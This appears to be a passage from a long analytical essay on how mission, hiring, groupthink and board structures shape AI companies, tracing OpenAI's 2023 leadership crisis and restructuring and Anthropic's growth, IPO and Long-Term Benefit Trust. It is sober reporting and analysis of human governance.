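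Besley and Ghatak warn that matching people to a mission can also entrench resistance to change and make an organisation more expensive to change. If the company in the table dropped its mission, it would have to raise the committed worker's bonus from 0.20 to 0.50 to keep her. This cost is useful to a company that hopes to hold itself to a safety promise, because it makes the promise more expensive to break. But the company would also have to pay it to change a mission that it discovered was mistaken.

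### What rapid growth does to commitment

Suppose a company has 200 employees, and 90% of them (180 people) are committed to its founding ideology. If nobody leaves, it must hire 5,100 more people to grow to 5,300.

| Share of new hires who are committed | Committed employees after growth | Share of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 | About 23% |
| 50% | 2,730 | About 52% |
| 90% | 4,770 | 90% |

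The original 180 make up only 3.4% of the larger company. After this much growth, the company's beliefs are essentially those of its later hires, unless socialisation changes their views. A founder who wants most of the staff to share an ideology has to screen for it throughout the expansion.

Strict screening requires a company to find many more qualified candidates than it hires. If a fifth of qualified candidates are committed, the company has to find 12,750 qualified candidates to make half of its 5,100 hires committed, and turn 7,650 away. To keep the share at 90%, it needs 22,950. There may not be that many for the hardest jobs. Brookings quotes one technologist's guess that about 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though it adds that the number has grown. If a fifth of those 100 were committed, all the companies that screen for commitment would be competing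 for the same 20 people.

Interviewers also make mistakes, particularly when candidates can read on the company's website what it hopes to hear. If 20% of candidates are committed, and interviewers pass 90% of them and 30% of the others, only about 43% of those who pass are committed. The company would pay for thousands of extra interviews and still hire mostly people who do not share its ideology. A reputation that discourages uncommitted people from applying can improve these odds, but good pay attracts them again.

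Screening also carries a legal risk. California forbids employers from controlling or directing employees' political activities, so a company there has to be careful when a belief about AI involves supporting or opposing a bill.

A company could save money by strictly screening the beliefs of only the few dozen people who decide what to train and release. They might then act coherently even if most of the staff had no strong views. But they would depend on thousands of other people to notice and report problems, and some of those people would not think the problems mattered.

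### How shared belief changes decisions

In *Culture Clash*, another 2010 paper, Van den Steen showed that managers who share their employees' beliefs can delegate more and monitor less, because they expect employees to make the choices they would have made themselves. People who share beliefs also coordinate faster, work harder and spend less time lobbying one another. He also found that they experiment less and gather less information, because people who already agree see less need to check.

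A shared fear of catastrophe may also help a company refuse a profitable risk. Its leaders can cancel a release without first persuading a sceptical workforce, and they know that people they cannot replace might leave if they go ahead. Google's staff had this kind of influence over Project Maven. But unity helps leaders carry out whatever the staff believe in, so a company of convinced accelerationists would be equally quick to ignore a warning.

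In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis gave the name groupthink to the way a close-knit group can talk itself into a bad decision. Members overrate the group's judgement and morality, put pressure on doubters and keep their own doubts quiet. One of his cases was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had objected in private memos but said little in the decisive meetings, and later regretted not saying more.

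Janis studied historical decisions, and it is easy to find groupthink in a decision once one knows that it failed. Matie Flowers tested two of his proposed causes in 1977 by giving teams a problem to discuss. Teams whose leader invited other views suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts than teams whose leader announced a preference at the start. How well the members knew one another made no clear difference, but this result may not apply to colleagues of many years, who have much more at stake than teams in a brief experiment. The result about leaders suggests a problem for AI companies, whose chief executives have already published their preferences at length.

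A shared ideology can make safety reviews much less effective. If five reviewers each have a 30% chance of noticing a fatal flaw and they think independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). If they think so much alike that they all notice it or all miss it, the chance is 30%, the same as with one reviewer.

Shared belief can also make the pursuit of power look like a duty. If everyone in a company is convinced that it is the most responsible developer, then gaining more computing power, customers and influence over governments seems to make the world safer. Each step is easier to justify than the last because the company has more to protect. If the staff of five companies each believe that theirs is the most responsible, at least four of those groups are wrong, but colleagues who all share the belief are unlikely to ask whether theirs is one of them.

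### Strong cultures in volatile industries

A company's culture may suit one environment and fail in another. *The strength of corporate culture and the reliability of firm performance* (Sorensen, 2002) tested whether companies with strong cultures have steadier financial results. It used John Kotter and James Heskett's survey of 207 large American companies in 22 industries. They asked senior managers to rate the strength of their competitors' cultures, including whether a competitor had made its values known through a creed and seriously tried to get its managers to follow it.

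In stable industries, companies with stronger cultures had more reliable results. As industries became more volatile, this advantage shrank and then disappeared. Sorensen had predicted this because he thought strong cultures make companies good at improving what they already do but less good at noticing when it no longer works.

James March suggested a reason in 1991, using a computer model of how organisations learn. In the model, employees gradually adopt the organisation's beliefs, while the organisation learns from employees whose beliefs are more accurate. If newcomers adopt its beliefs too quickly, the organisation loses the chance to learn from them. Moderate staff turnover can therefore improve the organisation's knowledge, even though the newcomers know less on average than the people they replace. In the dilution example, the 5,100 new hires weaken the founding ideology, but some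 of them may know things the first 200 do not.

AI is a highly volatile industry, so Sorensen's result suggests that a frontier developer should not count on a strong culture for reliability. It does not show that a strong culture would do harm. He studied large, established companies, which were rated by their rivals, and he looked at variation in financial results, which is very different from the risk of an AI catastrophe. He also measured the strength of each culture, not what its members believed. A company whose staff strongly believed in looking for their own mistakes might avoid much of the problem.

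### Can responsible employees make up an irresponsible company?

A company can act in a way that none of its employees would choose. One version of this argument starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose that racing ahead gives a company a 2% chance of causing human extinction and no risk of bankruptcy, while going slowly gives it a 5% chance of bankruptcy and no risk of extinction. Shareholders would lose their whole investment in either disaster, so a company that considered only their money would race, even though almost any employee would rather go slowly.

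The employees may go along anyway. The company pays them well, and its hiring may favour people who do not think much about catastrophe or who dislike speaking up. A risk team may know about the danger but rarely talk to the engineers. Those who do object face a coordination problem. If a release needs ten engineers, and the company can replace one or two of them in time but not four, four who refuse together can stop it. An engineer who refuses alone loses a job and changes nothing, so all ten may help with a release that none of them wants. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies whose habits protect profit tend to outlast the others.

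In an online discussion of the argument, an OpenAI employee gave a less sinister account. He wrote that for most people a job is just a job, and they care more about their pay, colleagues and families than about where the technology is going. He thought any company of more than ten people has to work constantly to maintain its culture, and that hiring gets much harder if the company insists on shared beliefs. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year he had been there. At that rate, he expected a culture to splinter into "little googletowns and amazontowns", where recent arrivals from the same former employer keep its habits.

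The arithmetic supports him. Even if nobody leaves, half the employees of a company that doubles every year have been there for less than a year, and only one in eight for more than three. But selection could also explain the staff's indifference. The same employee said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that others leave because of stress or because they feel sidelined. Another participant replied that a company which loses worried people at both stages has in effect filtered them out. A developer could tell the two explanations apart by surveying people when it offers them a job, after two years, and when they leave.

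Both accounts assume that employees either oppose the race or do not care about it. Many may support it because they think their company would use its power better than whoever replaced it. In the example, going slowly is still safer unless the company's bankruptcy would raise the risk of extinction by more than 40 percentage points (2% ÷ 5%). Few employees could believe that losing to a rival would add that much risk. They could more easily dispute the original numbers, for example by arguing that slow companies go bankrupt far more often than one time in 20.

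Brookings' venture capitalist is more hopeful about employees, because AI companies depend heavily on keeping them. He suggests that staff could elect a representative to the board or set up works councils, which are common in Europe and let employees advise management. This would help the ten engineers find out that they agreed before any of them had to refuse. It would do little at a company where the staff all believed that racing was the responsible thing to do.

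## What happened to shared purpose at OpenAI and Anthropic as they grew?

OpenAI and Anthropic both began as small groups of people who had joined largely for the mission. OpenAI's board could dismiss the chief executive to protect its mission, but when it dismissed him in November 2023, nearly all the staff sided with him and he returned within five days. Anthropic's seven founders have stayed united and kept control, while around half of its 5,300 employees have probably joined since early 2026. Some critics say this growth has diluted Anthropic's safety culture, and others say its staff agree with one another too much.

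### A nonprofit that needed billions

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors could put the mission first without depriving anyone of profits. But most of the pledged money never came, and the founders soon concluded that AGI would cost billions of dollars. They could not agree on who should control a for-profit arm, and Musk left the board in 2018. OpenAI later presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that it would probably need a for-profit arm, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

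In 2019 OpenAI, a nonprofit, created a company that could take investors' money, and limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit's board, which chose its own new members, controlled the company. The company warned investors that it would be wise to think of their investment as a donation.

Anthropic's founders were the first large group to leave over how OpenAI was pursuing its mission, although some former employees told Nolan that personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. It is similarly unclear whether the larger crisis that followed was about principles, personalities or both.

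### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three of them, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but giving no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

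The directors had the legal power to do this, but they could not make anyone stay. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. Within days, about 740 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in removing Altman. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to stay on the board.

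OpenAI's staff could see from the letter how many others would go with them, and Microsoft's offer meant that they would lose little by leaving. Staying without Altman might have cost them a lot of money, because investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares and his departure put the sale in doubt. The planned price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. An employee who hoped to sell $1 million of shares had a strong reason to sign, whatever she thought of Altman's honesty. Some employees later told reporters that they had felt pressure from colleagues. The fact that 96% signed is therefore weak evidence of how many agreed with Altman about AI.

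The staff also appealed to the mission, which they accused the directors of undermining. They wrote that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true, since OpenAI had promised in its Charter to put humanity first, and directors who thought the company had become dangerous should have been willing to close it. But the staff could answer that closing OpenAI would move its researchers to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would supervise them. The mission could not settle the dispute because both sides could use the same text to support their position.

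### Was the crisis about ideology?

Many people saw Altman's removal as a coup by effective altruists. Toner and McCauley had links to the movement, and Toner had just co-written a paper on costly signals that praised Anthropic for delaying Claude's release and criticised OpenAI over the release of ChatGPT. According to press reports, the board then asked Dario Amodei whether he would replace Altman and merge the two companies, and he declined. The directors had no obvious need to turn to a rival known for its fear of AI if they objected only to Altman's character.

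The directors gave a different explanation. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who was not known as an effective altruist. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that lawyers at the 2026 trial quoted her description of Altman as someone who would tell one person the opposite of what he told another. When they asked Altman whether he was honest, he first said "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes.

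The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for OpenAI's new board. In March 2024, OpenAI reported the firm's conclusion that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. This is useful evidence against the coup theory, but OpenAI published only a summary and had already reinstated Altman.

Honesty and safety are hard to separate in Altman's removal, because directors who must judge whether an AI system is safe enough depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them. A director with no interest in effective altruism could have voted to remove him for being unreliable, and a director who feared AI had even more reason to do so. Distrust was probably the immediate cause, and beliefs about AI probably made some directors take it more seriously. The directors barely explained their concerns, so it is unknown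 whether the staff would have shared them.

### The safety resignations of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work on controlling superintelligence. Both men resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in the spring, estimated that about half of the 30 or so people working there on the long-term dangers of AGI had left.

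Until that May, employees who left OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after Vox revealed it. The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

Each departure made the next dispute easier for OpenAI's leaders to win. In 2023, their opponents included the chief scientist and half the board. A year later, many of the people most likely to object were working for a competitor or criticising the company from outside.

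### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its old rights for about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, a stake worth $130 billion at the time. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them, and its safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. At first, however, the foundation's directors were mostly supervising themselves, because nearly the same people sat on both boards.

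Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. In May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. SFist reported that an antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft remained unresolved.

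The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust, so he could not rely on a breach he should have discovered before 2021. He said he had understood the full change only in 2023. Anyone who wants to enforce a mission in court faces a similar difficulty, because a company can move away from its purpose in steps that each seem too minor to sue over. By the time the change is obvious, the deadline for the important steps may have passed. State attorneys general are better placed to act early, as those of California and Delaware did in 2025.

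### Anthropic from seven founders to 5,300 employees

Ivan Vendrov, who held a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, was one of its early recruits, most of whom came from the AI safety community. His account shows how the company encouraged people to put the mission before money. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he recalls a recruiter asking whether he would pledge to give away two-thirds of his shares, as all the co-founders had. NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* retells his story of a co-founder who wrote to the staff, the day after the company brought in a sushi chef, that he would have preferred rice and beans.

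Vendrov soon doubted that the work served the mission. Anthropic was building products such as automated customer support to pay for larger models, and he felt it was "not doing what matters". He could not persuade his colleagues, and he resigned in April 2023 before any of his shares vested. He wrote his account from memory and warns readers not to treat his experience as a description of the whole company. If he is right, commercial work was straining the mission long before Anthropic was large.

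Growth has since changed who works at Anthropic. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If so, about 2,650 of the 5,300 employees have joined since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and have never worked there while the pledge was in force.

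Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Five people are a small sample, and those who leave a company tend to be less happy with it than those who stay. But their account fits what one would expect from such fast hiring.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised about $81 billion, the most in history. Investors had paid $83 a share, and the first trades were at $111.50. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates the employees' combined holdings at $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. Each founder held more than $20 billion in shares. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day.

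Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. This weakens their personal interest in the share price, since a founder with $20 billion would keep $4 billion. But they still have a reason to want a high price, because every rise gives their charities more to spend. A founder who expects to do great good with the money might be more reluctant to delay a product than one who only wanted a comfortable life.

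On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company." The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that he compared the company to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 (50% faster than before) and use the rest of its new ability to build models properly.

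### Coxon's resignation and the protest

Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, then resigned that September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his argument that researchers can see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. But he told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's efforts on safety were sincere, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr.

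Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. That makes his sincerity easier to believe, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. But The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, so his resignation is poor evidence that its culture had decayed. It better supports the idea that someone can accept Anthropic's account of the danger, believe in its good intentions and still reject its case for building AI.

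Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". So the two men disagreed more about whether a responsible person should keep working there than about the facts.

On the day of the listing, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had tried to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. The response addresses the charge that Anthropic abandoned its mission, but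 not the protesters' belief that the mission itself is dangerous.

### Are Anthropic's staff too sure of themselves?

Other critics complain that Anthropic has too much shared belief. *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an NDTV opinion column, cites former employees who said they found it difficult to contradict the company's prevailing view on existential risk. The column warns of groupthink among the founders, who believe both that disaster may be near and that Anthropic has a special role in preventing it.

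Amodei spreads his ideas among his staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). One former employee told the Post that many colleagues see Anthropic gaining more power as responsible because they believe they are building AI for all humanity, according to The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?*. D'Ancona's *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026) is harsher, calling the company's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality".

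A company can have a diluted culture and too much agreement at the same time if new employees repeat the company's view to fit in but care less than the founders about acting on it. Few of them would then resist a profitable release that conflicted with safety. Employees may also agree that Anthropic should be in the lead but disagree about how much of that lead to give up.

The evidence for uniformity is also anecdotal, and some of it suggests the opposite. Two months before Anthropic sold its shares, Hubinger publicly contradicted any impression that the company had the problem under control. Vendrov found leaders who could take criticism. But neither man's experience shows that an employee could persuade Anthropic to stop building more powerful models.

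### Who can remove whom

Both companies are now public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, shareholders who own at least 2% of a listed public benefit corporation, or $2 million worth of its shares, can sue if it fails to weigh its public purpose against profit. Many of Anthropic's employees probably qualify. But few such companies have listed, and those that have are far smaller than Anthropic, so nobody knows how a court would judge a choice between safety and hundreds of billions of dollars. In practice, the mission depends more on who chooses the directors than on the threat of a lawsuit.

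| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The nonprofit's directors chose new members themselves | The OpenAI Foundation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three and nominates a fourth; shareholders elect three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The nonprofit's board | The company's board | The company's board |
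| How could others defeat the body that guards the mission? | Staff and investors could threaten to leave | Staff and investors could threaten to leave | All seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders could dissolve the trust |
| Has anyone tested it? | Yes; the board gave way in five days | No known clash | No known clash |

Anthropic's trust is meant to have five trustees, who cannot profit from the company's shares. The OpenAI Foundation's original stake in OpenAI was worth $130 billion. If a delayed product cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, that stake would lose $13 billion, which the foundation could otherwise have spent on its charitable work. Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing from a similar delay, so they should find it easier to insist on one.

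The trustees are said to choose most of the board, but they may have less control than that suggests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, only through the directors they elect. They control three of the seven seats outright. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* adds that they nominate the director for the seventh seat, who may break a tie, but need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The article says the founders are likely to control this committee, and Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on it. If the trustees wanted to remove her brother and the seventh director disagreed, they could not replace that director without the committee's consent.

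The founders vote as a bloc through a company called Founder LLC. Each of the seven has one vote, and a majority decides how to use their combined 50.1% of the vote, so four founders can outvote every other shareholder on most matters. Dissolving the trust requires the agreement of all seven, plus a majority of the shareholders who can vote on the question. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over safety, such as whether to hold back a model for further tests.

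This would resemble what happened at OpenAI in 2023, except that Anthropic's founders and staff would not have to threaten to leave. The trust is therefore weakest when employees agree with the founders, so the uniform staff that critics complain about is a weakness in Anthropic's governance as well as its culture. Employees who disagreed with the founders could protect the trust by voting to keep it.

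Once most of Anthropic's founders have left, their special share will disappear and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks it looks more designed for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. The trustees may be good at spotting conflicts of interest but still need others to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

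### A letter across company lines

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, so they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

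Signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Dario Amodei and at least three of Anthropic's other founders signed. So did John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, later worked at Anthropic and was by then at Thinking Machines. Staff at Microsoft and Mistral also signed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*. Guidelight AI Standards, which Adler co-founded, was one of the groups that helped to organise the statement, and Amodei signed it despite Adler's view of Anthropic.

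The signatories held different beliefs. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that humanity had to coordinate to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found others much less convinced. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped any new rules would not become excessive. They could all sign because the statement asked only for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

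OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic employees took little risk by signing a statement that their chief executive had signed. The Meta signatures are stronger evidence of personal conviction, because Mark Zuckerberg was soon arguing against even short delays to releases.

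The employees who signed in 2026 would have made up less than a quarter of Anthropic's staff in November, even if they had all worked there. They asked the government for help and did not say that they would stop work if it refused. Almost everyone at OpenAI supported the 2023 letter, which set a deadline and made a threat, and a rival employer was ready to hire them all.
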